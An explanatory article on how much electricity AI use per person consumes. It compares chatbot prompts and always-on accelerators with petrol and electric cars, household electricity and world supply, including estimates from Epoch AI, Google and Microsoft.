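# Energy use of AI per person, compared with driving and the world's electricity supply

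## Units and yardsticks: a car, a home and one person's share of the world's electricity

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on computers in data centres and use electricity each time someone asks them for something. The energy use of AI per person is the part of that electricity that goes to serve one individual. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day accounts for less than a watt, averaged over the day, while someone who keeps a specialised chip busy without a break accounts for a kilowatt or more, over a thousand times as much. The upper end has begun to matter with the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps with little human input.

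An AI that worked for you day and night, drawing a steady kilowatt, would use about two and a half times as much energy as an electric car. It would use about half as much as a typical American petrol car, if one compares the electricity at the plug with the energy in the petrol tank. If one also counts the fuel burnt at the power station, the AI can use more than the petrol car.

### Where the electricity goes

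Most AI systems that people talk to are large language models, programs that use a very large set of numbers to predict the next piece of text. Developers set those numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of writing. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

Inference works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word question is about 130 tokens. The model processes the question, then writes its answer one token at a time, taking account of each new token before it produces the next. Every token requires more arithmetic, so long documents and long answers use more energy than short ones. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, that one chatbot reply takes around 100 trillion calculations.

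An ordinary computer processor would take far too long to do the calculations AI needs, so data centres use accelerators, which are specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once. Many people call them GPUs (graphics processing units) because the design was first used to draw images on a screen. Nearly all the electricity an accelerator uses becomes heat, and the building uses additional electricity to remove it.

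Training also uses energy, but estimates of one person's AI use mostly leave it out. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) concludes that inference probably uses more electricity than training. It estimates that training Grok 4, a large model from xAI, used about 0.2% as much electricity as all AI did in 2025. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, since many companies train many models, and Ostrovsky points out that the final training run takes only a small part of the computing used for research and development. The true share for training and research must be well above 0.2%, though nobody outside the companies can say how much.

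### Watts and watt-hours

A watt (W) is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in an hour at a rate of one watt. A 1,000 W heater running for an hour uses 1,000 Wh, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. Using 1 kWh over a whole day is an average rate of about 42 W (1,000 Wh ÷ 24 hours). The usual unit for whole countries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kWh.

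Converting energy use to a continuous rate makes it easier to compare machines that run for different lengths of time. The typical American car covers about 31 miles a day, which takes roughly an hour at an average of 30 miles an hour. The engine burns petrol at a rate of about 45 kW during that hour and uses nothing for the other 23, so the car averages 2 kW over the day. An accelerator draws modest power, but its energy use adds up because it runs all day.

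Counting prompts, the requests that people type, would be simpler than counting watt-hours, but it is a very poor measure of energy use. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather compares it to measuring driving by the number of trips, when a trip may be to the corner shop or across a continent.

The table gives the yardsticks in both forms. The figures for countries and for the world cover all electricity, including what factories, offices and shops use.

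| Yardstick | Working | kWh a day | Continuous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US petrol car | 11,500 miles ÷ 22.2 miles per gallon × 33.7 kWh ÷ 365 | 48 | 2.0 kW |
| Electric car, same distance | 11,500 miles × 0.30 kWh ÷ 365 | 9.5 | 390 W |
| US home, electricity only | 863 kWh a month × 12 ÷ 365 | 28 | 1.2 kW |
| The same, per resident | 28.4 kWh ÷ 2.4 people | 12 | 490 W |
| World electricity, per person | 3,900 kWh a year ÷ 365 | 10.7 | 445 W |
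| US electricity, per person | 13,100 kWh a year ÷ 365 | 36 | 1.5 kW |
| EU electricity, per person | 6,200 kWh a year ÷ 365 | 17 | 710 W |
| China's electricity, per person | 7,500 kWh a year ÷ 365 | 21 | 860 W |
| India's electricity, per person | 1,400 kWh a year ÷ 365 | 3.8 | 160 W |
| All primary energy, world, per person | 177,000 TWh a year ÷ 8.1 billion people ÷ 365 | 60 | 2.5 kW |

### The two cars

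The figures for the petrol car come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle* assumes that the average petrol vehicle on American roads does 22.2 miles per gallon and about 11,500 miles a year, so it burns 518 gallons a year. The official conversion is 33.7 kWh of energy per gallon, which the Department of Energy's *Efficiency of EVs for Model Year 2024* (2024) also uses. The car therefore uses about 17,500 kWh a year.

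According to the Department of Energy, petrol vehicles of the 2024 model year ranged from 9 to 57 miles per gallon. Driven the same 11,500 miles a year, the least efficient would average 4.9 kW and the best hybrid about 780 W. The EPA's *Text Version of the Electric Vehicle Label* assumes 15,000 miles a year to estimate fuel costs for new cars. At that distance, the typical petrol car would average 2.6 kW.

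Hausfather's figure for the electric car, 0.30 kWh a mile, is a little low. The official ratings in *Fuel Economy of 2025 All-Electric Vehicles* include an Audi Q4 at 29 kWh per 100 miles, but also versions of the larger Audi Q6 at 34 and 35. Recurrent, a company that collects data on electric cars, gives an average of 3 miles per kWh across all model years in *What are the industry averages for range, battery size, and efficiency?*, and 2.8 for 2025 models, as carmakers have turned to heavier vehicles. At 2.8 miles per kWh, the yardstick rises by a fifth, from 390 W to about 470 W, which is still less than a quarter of the petrol car's figure.

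Both cars are yardsticks for a fairly rich person. The world has somewhat over a billion passenger cars for more than eight billion people, or roughly one for every six or seven. Most people don't own a car, so a comparison that makes AI's energy use look small beside "your car" doesn't apply to them.

### Homes and shares of the grid

The average American home bought 863 kWh of electricity a month in 2024, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office. The average was 855 kWh in 2023, according to the EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill*, and 899 kWh in 2022. These averages work out to about 28 to 30 kWh a day, close to Ostrovsky's round figure of 29.

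Household electricity use varies widely with climate and equipment. The EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024) reports 14,774 kWh per customer in Louisiana in 2022 and 6,178 in Hawaii. Purchase figures also leave out some of the electricity that homes generate on their roofs. In Hawaii in 2020, homes consumed an average of 7,976 kWh but purchased 6,446. The yardstick of 28 kWh a day covers only electricity, so a home that burns gas for heat uses much more energy in total.

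A home's electricity is also shared among the people who live there. The EIA counts 143 million residential customers for a US population of about 346 million, or 2.4 people per customer. Home electricity therefore comes to about 490 W per person, a third of the 1.5 kW per person that the whole US economy uses. The rest powers workplaces, shops, schools and factories. The right comparison depends on what the AI is for. An agent that writes software for an employer should be compared with the 1.5 kW figure, and a chatbot that suggests recipes with the 490 W figure.

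*Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, puts world electricity demand in 2025 at 31,779 TWh. That is an average of 3.63 TW (a terawatt is a trillion watts) over the year's 8,760 hours. Each person's equal share is 3.9 megawatt-hours (3,900 kWh) a year, or 445 W. *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a lower total of 28,200 TWh for the same year, and DevelopmentAid's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* reports a later revision to 28,600 TWh. The totals differ because Ember's is close to everything that power stations generate, while the IEA's is nearer to what reaches customers after losses on the way. On the IEA's count, a person's share is about 400 W.

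Few people's electricity use matches the world average. The average American accounts for about three times as much and the average Indian for about a third. India has the lowest use per person of the ten largest electricity markets that Ember lists, and many poorer countries fall far below it. China was below the world average as recently as 2008 but is now at nearly double it, and Al Majalla's *Electricity consumption* places it ahead of Germany, France and the United Kingdom per person. Much of China's use is industrial, so its 860 W per person doesn't show how much electricity a Chinese household uses. The same is true of the European Union's 710 W.

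### Why petrol and electricity are not like for like

The petrol car uses five times as much energy as the electric one to cover the same distance, though both do about the same amount of work on the road, because it loses more energy as waste heat. A petrol engine turns some of the heat from its fuel into motion and loses the rest through the radiator and exhaust. Ritchie's *Most of the energy you put into a gasoline car is wasted* gives an average efficiency of 20%, with a range of about 16% to 25%. At that average, nearly 10 kWh of the 48 kWh a typical car uses each day goes into turning the wheels.

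An electric motor wastes much less energy. According to *Where the Energy Goes*, a guide that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for the US government, 65% to 69% of the electricity reaches the wheels of an electric car. Braking recovers about another 22%, which brings the total to around 90%. Of 9.5 kWh at the plug, about 8.4 kWh does useful work.

But coal, gas and nuclear power stations are heat engines too, and they lose more heat than they turn into electricity, so much of the waste happens before the electricity reaches the car. Energy Education's *Miles per gallon gasoline equivalent*, an online encyclopedia entry, criticises the official 33.7 kWh conversion for this reason. The conversion counts petrol as heat but electricity as something close to work, and so overstates the efficiency of electric cars, usually by a factor of about 3.

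There are two ways to measure energy use. Delivered energy is what the customer receives, as petrol in the tank or electricity at the plug. Primary energy is the energy that went in, before losses in power stations and engines. Electricity's share of the world's energy depends on the measure. Our World in Data puts it at 18% of primary energy, and the IEA puts it at 21% of final consumption, the energy that reaches users.

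To move from delivered to primary energy, one can multiply electricity by 3, as though every kWh came from a station that burns fuel at one-third efficiency. This is harsh on today's grid, since modern gas plants do better than that and wind, sun and falling water burn no fuel at all. Ember's figures for 2025 allow a milder estimate. Fossil fuels supplied 57.4% of the world's electricity and nuclear power 8.9%. Applying the factor of 3 to those two and a factor of 1 to the rest gives an average of about 2.3. (Some statisticians credit wind and solar power with the fuel that they displace, which pushes the average back towards 3.)

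| kWh a day | Delivered | Primary, all from fuel-burning stations (× 3) | Primary, world's 2025 mix (× 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US petrol car | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Electric car | 9.5 | 28 | 22 |
| US home | 28 | 85 | 66 |
| World electricity, per person | 10.7 | 32 | 25 |
| AI drawing a steady 1 kW | 24 | 72 | 56 |

The petrol car's figure stays the same when converted to primary energy because petrol is already a fuel. It is slightly too low, since oil companies also use energy to extract the oil, refine it and truck the petrol to filling stations.

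Whether an AI uses more energy than a petrol car therefore depends on how the energy is counted. An AI that draws a kilowatt day and night uses half as much delivered energy as the car, but more primary energy by either method of counting. To match the car, the AI would have to draw 2 kW continuously on delivered energy, about 860 W on primary energy with the world's present mix of power stations, or about 660 W on primary energy if all the electricity comes from burning fuel.

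The electric car is a steadier comparison because it and the accelerator can draw on the same grid. Power station losses then apply to both, so the break-even point stays at about 390 W.

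## What it would take to run an accelerator for every person

Some people in the AI industry expect everyone to exceed that 390 W many times over. In September 2025, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said, "You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU." He thought the world would need about 10 billion of them.

### Brockman's proposal

Brockman was speaking to the business channel CNBC alongside Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The two companies had just agreed to build data centres for OpenAI with at least 10 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is a billion watts) of Nvidia systems, according to Salian's post on Nvidia's blog, *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce 'the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History'*.

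Brockman bases his reasoning on agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future* quotes him describing "an agent that's going to do work proactively for you while you're asleep". A chatbot works only when somebody types, and a person can read and type for only so many minutes a day. An agent that works unattended could keep a chip busy 24 hours a day. If everyone had such an agent and each agent needed a whole chip, the world would need as many chips as people. Brockman's 10 billion is somewhat more than the 8.2 billion people alive today.

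He also said the industry was "three orders of magnitude off", or short by a factor of about a thousand. Two months before the interview, according to Tom's Hardware, Altman had talked of 100 million GPUs, a hundredth of Brockman's number.

In June 2026 Brockman told a conference that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, as Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports. He said that computing power was already short at that level of use, and that there would never be enough to satisfy all the demand.

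Products like those he had in mind have since reached the public. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, and on 2 December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*). Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Having an account is far from keeping a chip running all night, and neither the price nor the number of accounts shows how much computing a typical owner uses.

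Brockman has a stake in the answer. *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, a Fortune profile by Goldman (2025), describes him as the executive in charge of a building programme to which OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion when its revenue was about $13 billion a year. Critics she cites doubt that demand will grow fast enough to justify the spending. His figure of 10 billion is better treated as an ambition than as a forecast, but it is specific enough to calculate how much electricity would be needed.

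### From the chip to the building

Chipmakers give each accelerator a thermal design power, the most it should draw under sustained load. Most headlines use this number, which covers only the chip. The server also needs power for its ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, and the building needs more for cooling and transformer losses. Engineers measure the building's share by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that the building adds 20% to the computers' power use.

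Nvidia rates its H100, an accelerator from 2022, at 700 W. A standard server with eight of them draws at most 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, and the data centre adds 10% to 20%. Epoch AI therefore puts the total at up to about 1,500 W per chip, more than twice the chip's rating.

Newer chips draw more power. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, is rated at 1,400 W. Customers buy it in racks, tall cabinets that hold 72 chips wired together as one machine. A rack typically draws 132 to 140 kW, according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a dealer's guide. The upper figure works out to about 1,950 W per chip.

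The power a data centre needs beyond its computing equipment depends on who runs it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. At a PUE of 1.3, a GB300 needs about 2,500 W. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives a lower total of 2,120 W. Most of the difference comes from the building's overhead, since 1,950 W before overhead becomes 2,120 W at a PUE of 1.09, Google's average across its data centres in 2025.

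OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, allows a check against a real site. Crusoe (2025), the company that built it, planned eight buildings with up to 50,000 chips each, or 400,000 in all. The chips are GB200s, the 1,200 W predecessor of the GB300. Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two chips, but Epoch AI has found that figures like Crusoe's usually count single chips. Crusoe puts the full site's power at 1.2 GW, or 3 kW per chip. Press reports often give 1 GW, which would be 2.5 kW per chip.

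Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip are below or above 2.5 kW depending on whether they include cooling and electrical losses. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, gives 103 MW of computing equipment per building, or about 2.1 kW per chip, before those losses. With them included, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building, or 2.9 kW per chip, after comparing six sources whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

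The higher figures are capacities, which have to cover the hottest afternoon with every chip at work. The site's average draw over a year is lower. Abilene's 2.1 kW of equipment per chip would come to 2.5 kW at a PUE of 1.2. Sherwood News lists the OpenAI–Nvidia agreement at 10 GW for 4 to 5 million GPUs, or 2 to 2.5 kW each. So 2.5 kW is a fair figure for a chip of the GB300's generation running at full load, but the builder needs to allow nearer 3 kW.

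Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, draws even more power. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report two standard power settings, 1,800 W for the most work per watt and 2,300 W for the most work per chip. The higher setting raises the rack's power by 20% and its speed by much less. These numbers are less certain than the GB300's. Spheron, a chip rental company, notes that Nvidia has published neither the 2,300 W rating nor any power figure for the rack, and that the circulating rack estimates, 190 kW and 230 kW, both come from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. AMD's rival chip, the MI455X, should draw about 1.7 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*.

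| Chip | Chip alone | With its share of the server or rack | With the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1,275 W | about 1,500 W |
| Nvidia GB300 (2025) | 1,400 W | about 1,950 W | about 2,500 W |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), efficient setting | 1,800 W | about 2,600 W | about 3,400 W |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), full power | 2,300 W | about 3,200 W | about 4,100 W |

The Rubin rows use Kuo's rack estimates and the same PUE of 1.3 as the GB300. The resulting figures may be too high for new buildings, because operators can cool Rubin with 45°C water, in some designs without chillers.

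Power per chip has therefore more than doubled in four years, but each chip also does much more work. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early tests in which Rubin produced about twice as much output per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary speeds, and up to five times as much at the highest speed the GB300 could reach. One chip per person thus provides more AI with every generation, but also uses more electricity.

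### Miles, homes and the world's electricity

The table makes the comparison at three power levels: 0.7 kW for an H100 chip alone, 1.5 kW for an H100 including its share of the power used by the server and building, and 2.5 kW for a GB300 on the same basis. In each case the accelerator runs at full load day and night for one person. The table includes 0.7 kW because people often quote that figure, but it is too low, since a chip can't run without a server and a building.

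| One accelerator, always on | 0.7 kW | 1.5 kW | 2.5 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 16.8 kWh | 36 kWh | 60 kWh |
| Same energy in a typical US petrol car | 11 miles | 24 miles | 40 miles |
| Same energy in an electric car | 56 miles | 120 miles | 200 miles |
| Same electricity in average US homes | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| One each for 8.2 billion people | 5.7 TW | 12.3 TW | 20.5 TW |
| Multiple of the world's present electricity | 1.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

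Running one accelerator at 2.5 kW for 24 hours uses 60 kWh. The same energy would take a petrol car 40 miles, at about 1.5 kWh a mile, or an electric car 200 miles, at 0.30 kWh a mile. Running one for each of 8.2 billion people would take 20.5 TW, compared with the world's present electricity supply of 3.63 TW.

The typical American drives about 31 miles a day, so an always-on GB300 uses more energy than a petrol car driven that far, even before counting losses at the power station. An H100 at 1.5 kW uses less than the petrol car when measured at the plug, but about 70% more after counting the fuel burnt to make its electricity at the world's present mix of power stations. The electric car uses less energy than either accelerator in every column. Its owner would have to drive it 200 miles every day to use as much electricity as a GB300, or about 170 miles in one of the heavier 2025 models.

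Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, point out that the average American home draws only slightly more than the 1,200 W rating of a single GB200 chip. Including its share of the server and the building, the chip uses 2.5 kW, about as much as two homes. Goldman's rule of thumb that a gigawatt supplies roughly 750,000 American homes gives nearly the same answer, since a gigawatt runs 400,000 chips at 2.5 kW each.

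Accelerators for everyone in the world would draw 20.5 TW, more than the electricity system was built to supply. Over a year they would use about 180,000 TWh, as much as all the primary energy people now use, including the oil in their cars and the gas in their boilers. That counts only the electricity delivered to the data centres. Generating it with the present mix of power stations would take more than twice as much primary energy.

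Giving everyone the same chip would also increase electricity use by very different proportions in different countries. The 2.5 kW per person is 1.7 times the average American's present share of national electricity use, including factories and offices, and about 16 times the average Indian's.

Fewer accelerators would be easier to power. Altman's 100 million GPUs would need about 250 GW at 2.5 kW each, or 7% of the world's present electricity. Goldman reports that OpenAI had committed by November 2025 to about 30 GW of computing capacity. That is less than 4 W per person worldwide, but it would run about 12 million GB300s, close to one each for the 10 to 20 million people whom Brockman counted as users of agents in June 2026. OpenAI could not give all of that capacity to those users, because it also has to train its models and serve the other billion or so people who use ChatGPT. Cost and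 the time it takes to build power stations make the gap between 30 GW and 20 TW even harder to close.

### The petawatt error

Some press coverage of the interview greatly overstated the electricity the proposal would need. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* criticized Brockman for not mentioning the "petawatt-scale electricity" that 10 billion GPUs would require. A petawatt is a thousand terawatts, about 275 times the average output of all the world's power stations.

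Ten billion chips at 0.7 to 2.5 kW each need 7 to 25 TW, so the claim of a petawatt is at least 40 times too high. Even if every chip were a Rubin at full power, which needs about 4 kW including the building's share, the total would be 40 TW, or 4% of a petawatt. Reaching a petawatt would take 100 kW per chip, which is most of the power of a 72-chip rack.

The most likely explanation is that the writer confused power with energy. The figure would have been right with the word "hours" added to the unit. Ten billion chips running for a year at 0.7 to 2.5 kW would use about 60 to 220 petawatt-hours, roughly two to seven times the 32 petawatt-hours or so that the world now generates in a year.

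### Full load and no sharing

The totals in the table are upper limits for a world with one chip per person, because they assume that every chip runs at full power and that nobody shares one, neither of which is true in data centres.

Accelerators that answer requests rarely draw their maximum power. Epoch AI assumed an average draw of about 70% of peak when it estimated the energy used by a ChatGPT question. At that rate, an H100 would draw about 1.05 kW instead of 1.5 kW, and a GB300 would draw 1.75 kW instead of 2.5 kW. A GB300 for every person would then take 14.4 TW instead of 20.5 TW, which is still four times the world's present electricity supply. Chu and colleagues add that several large operators deliberately run their chips below maximum power, either to get more work from each watt or because they are short of power.

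Sharing probably makes a bigger difference, since data centres process many people's requests on the same chip at once. One chip per person would not be enough to run a leading model. Ibarra and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion numbers. Stored at a little over four bits each, these take up about 1,490 gigabytes, while a Rubin chip holds 288. It takes six chips just to hold the model, and one person's requests would leave them idle much of the time. Brockman's "dedicated GPU" only makes sense as one chip's worth of time on large machines shared by many people.

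Other factors would raise the totals. They leave out training and chip manufacture, although Epoch AI thinks manufacture probably takes much less energy than running the chips. More importantly, one chip per person is Brockman's assumption, and he has since described a much heavier user. On a 2026 podcast, according to StationLM's transcript, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that each person would become the "CEO of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of agents". Most of those agents would presumably be idle at any moment, or small enough for thousands to fit on a chip. But if they kept ten GB300s busy, their owner would be using 25 kW, as much electricity as 21 American homes.

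## The case that one person's AI use is small

Brockman's 10 billion chips are for a future in which agents work for people around the clock. Most people who use AI today type questions into a chatbot, and Epoch AI, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie and the blogger Andy Masley, a former physics teacher, say the electricity this uses hardly matters. Twenty questions a day use an average of about a quarter of a watt, a ten-thousandth of what one GB300 needs at full load.

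The argument that one person's AI use is small starts from the energy used by a single prompt. The accepted figure for that energy has fallen tenfold since 2023.

### Where the 3 watt-hour figure came from

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated in the journal *Joule* that a ChatGPT question used about 3 Wh. Journalists and other researchers repeated the number for years, often adding that this was ten times as much electricity as a Google search used. The search figure came from Google, which had put it at 0.3 Wh in 2009.

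De Vries started with SemiAnalysis's estimate of what ChatGPT cost to run. SemiAnalysis assumed a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), running on Nvidia's A100, the generation of chip before the H100. It also assumed a question of 4,000 tokens and an answer of 2,000. De Vries calculated the energy use by assuming that the servers drew their maximum power, 800 W per chip.

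Epoch AI found that the biggest mistake in de Vries's figure was the assumed answer length of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Answers in a large collection of real chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 300 tokens. The newer chips and leaner models of 2025 explain much of the remaining gap.

Sasha Luccioni and colleagues also measured a high figure, roughly 4 Wh per request, when they ran BLOOM, an open model about as large as the one de Vries had assumed. But their machines handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time, whereas commercial services rely on batching, in which each chip handles many requests at once.

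### Epoch AI's estimate, step by step

Early in 2025 Epoch AI redid the calculation for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI has never published the model's size, so Epoch AI used a high guess of 400 billion parameters. It assumed that a quarter of them were active for any one token, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Each active parameter needs about two calculations per token.

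| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per token | 100 billion active parameters × 2 | 200 billion |
| Calculations per answer | 200 billion × 500 tokens | 100 trillion |
| Chip time at top speed | 100 trillion ÷ 989 trillion a second (H100) | 0.1 seconds |
| Chip time in practice | 0.1 seconds ÷ 10% utilisation | 1 second |
| Average power, all-in | 1,500 W × 70% | 1,050 W |
| Energy per answer | 1,050 W × 1 second ÷ 3,600 | 0.29 Wh |

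One second is this answer's share of the chip's time. The answer takes longer than that to appear because the chip is working on many others in the same period.

Utilisation is the least certain step. A chip writing text spends most of its time waiting for data from its memory, so it does far fewer calculations than it could while still drawing most of its maximum power. Epoch AI checked its 10% against market prices. Many firms compete to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so their prices should be close to cost. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour, and at top speed it would have produced a million tokens for 22 cents. The firms charged $3.50 on average, which implies a utilisation of about 6%. That is a share of the chip's speed in simpler 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice the 16-bit speed in the table, so the equivalent 16-bit figure is about 13%. If the firms were making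 a profit, the real figure was higher and the energy per answer lower.

Epoch AI chose cautious values throughout. For example, it assumed an answer of 500 tokens, nearly twice the average in the collection of conversations. Other plausible assumptions gave results from about 0.1 to 4 Wh.

The estimate holds for short questions. When someone uploads a long document, the model must process all of it before answering, and in the standard design part of that work grows with the square of the length. Epoch AI estimated that a question about a 10,000-token article uses around 2.5 Wh and one about 100,000 tokens, roughly 200 pages, uses almost 40 Wh. The system stores the results, so follow-up questions in the same conversation don't repeat this work. Newer designs probably use less energy on long documents, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI used them.

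### Google's measurement and Altman's number

Google was the first large provider to publish a measurement from its own working system. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The study measured the power drawn by the machines serving Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh.

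The figure depends heavily on what is counted. Elsworth and colleagues would have reported 0.10 Wh if they had counted only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres. Even their fuller count leaves out training, data storage, the internet outside Google's network and the user's own phone or laptop. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) noted that it also leaves out images and video. The figure can go out of date quickly, as Google reported that it had been 33 times higher a year earlier.

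Two months before Google's paper, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He compared this to running an oven for a little over a second, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks ChatGPT's energy usage is nothing to worry about*. He gave no method and did not say whether the figure included cooling or idle machines. Ritchie gives it little weight for that reason in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, but finds it more believable because Epoch AI had independently reached a similar number.

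### Microsoft's simulation

A single figure for energy per query doesn't show how much short and long answers differ. To estimate that spread, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, simulated 10,000 queries on H100 servers. Their study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, was later published in *Joule*. They took the speeds of three open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, from Nvidia's benchmarks, then randomly varied the answer length, the power draw and the data center's energy overhead within realistic ranges.

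With a median answer of 300 tokens, the median query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Oviedo and colleagues also simulated reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. With a median of 5,000 tokens, the median query used 3.91 Wh, about 13 times as much. The simulation probably underestimates the energy used for the longest answers, because it held the chips' speed constant, whereas real systems slow down.

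They also compared their results with earlier estimates and found that those ignoring batching and other routine optimisations, including one from the IEA, were 4 to 20 times too high.

By July 2026, Epoch AI's own guide gave a higher figure. In it, Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. More than 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, which devote little computing to reasoning.

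### Twenty prompts a day

Twenty prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each come to 6 Wh, or 0.25 W averaged over 24 hours. A person's equal share of the world's electricity is 445 W, about 1,800 times as much.

The energy used by one prompt would move a typical American petrol car about one foot. A day's use of 20 prompts would move it 21 feet, or an electric car a little over 100 feet. If all 8.2 billion people sent 20 prompts a day, the chips and the buildings that house them would draw about 2 GW. That is less than two data centres the size of OpenAI's at Abilene would draw, and about 0.06% of the world's electricity.

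Twenty messages a day is well above average. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) cites usage data that imply about 26 messages a week per active ChatGPT user in 2025, or fewer than four a day.

Masley makes the fullest argument from these numbers in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. A person's energy use varies from day to day by far more than any plausible number of prompts could add, so a chart of it would look the same before and after they started using ChatGPT. Masley concludes that telling people to use it less for the climate's sake wastes effort that could go to cutting emissions from flights, diet or heating. Some people object that every bit matters, but he says nobody worries about amounts this small elsewhere, such as the last few drops of water in a cooking pot. Ritchie checked his assumptions in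 *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* and agreed with him.

In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Masley estimates that a prompt emits 0.28 grams of carbon dioxide, about as much as driving a saloon car five feet. The distance is five feet rather than one because he counts carbon dioxide instead of energy and includes training and chip manufacture. By his figures, an American would need to send between 1,000 and 2,000 prompts in a day to raise their emissions by 1%.

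The argument is strong because one person can type and read only so much. To use as much energy as an electric car driven 31 miles a day, someone would have to send about 31,000 prompts of 0.3 Wh every day, or about one every three seconds without sleeping.

### Typical prompts and average prompts

A median describes a typical prompt, but total energy use depends on the mean, which a few very heavy requests can pull far above the median. Google's researchers chose the median because, they argued, outliers would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. They also calculated it in an unusual way, ranking Google's models by average energy per prompt and reporting the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Google must know the total energy and the number of prompts, so it could have published the mean as well.

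Garland and Heneghan modelled a mix of chat, document, coding and reasoning requests and found a median of 0.297 Wh per request and a mean of 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the energy. A hundred requests from this mix would use about 80 Wh, while multiplying the median by a hundred gives 30 Wh. The ratio of mean to median depends on the mix, which they chose for illustration.

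Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would need 0.73 GWh, including spare machines and networking. That is 0.73 Wh each, more than twice their median. If a tenth of the queries were long reasoning ones, the total would rise to 1.7 GWh.

The table shows what 20 prompts a day would use on a range of these figures.

| Energy per prompt | Energy a day | Continuous power | Same energy in a petrol car | If everyone did it |
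|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh (Elsworth and colleagues, median) | 4.8 Wh | 0.20 W | 17 feet | 1.6 GW |
| 0.3 Wh (Epoch AI, typical) | 6 Wh | 0.25 W | 21 feet | 2.1 GW |
| 0.6 Wh (Ostrovsky, with development) | 12 Wh | 0.5 W | 42 feet | 4.1 GW |
| 0.8 Wh (Garland and Heneghan, mean) | 16 Wh | 0.7 W | 56 feet | 5.5 GW |
| 3.9 Wh (Oviedo and colleagues, long reasoning) | 78 Wh | 3.3 W | 270 feet | 27 GW |
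| 40 Wh (Epoch AI, 200-page document) | 800 Wh | 33 W | half a mile | 270 GW |

Using the mean instead of the median nearly triples the result but leaves it under a watt. Someone who asks only long reasoning questions still uses less than 1% of an American's share of home electricity. The conclusion weakens only in the last row, where a person who uploads 20 different 200-page documents every day would use about 33 W, or 7% of that share, if Epoch AI's pessimistic estimate for long inputs is right.

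### Training and other costs outside the figure

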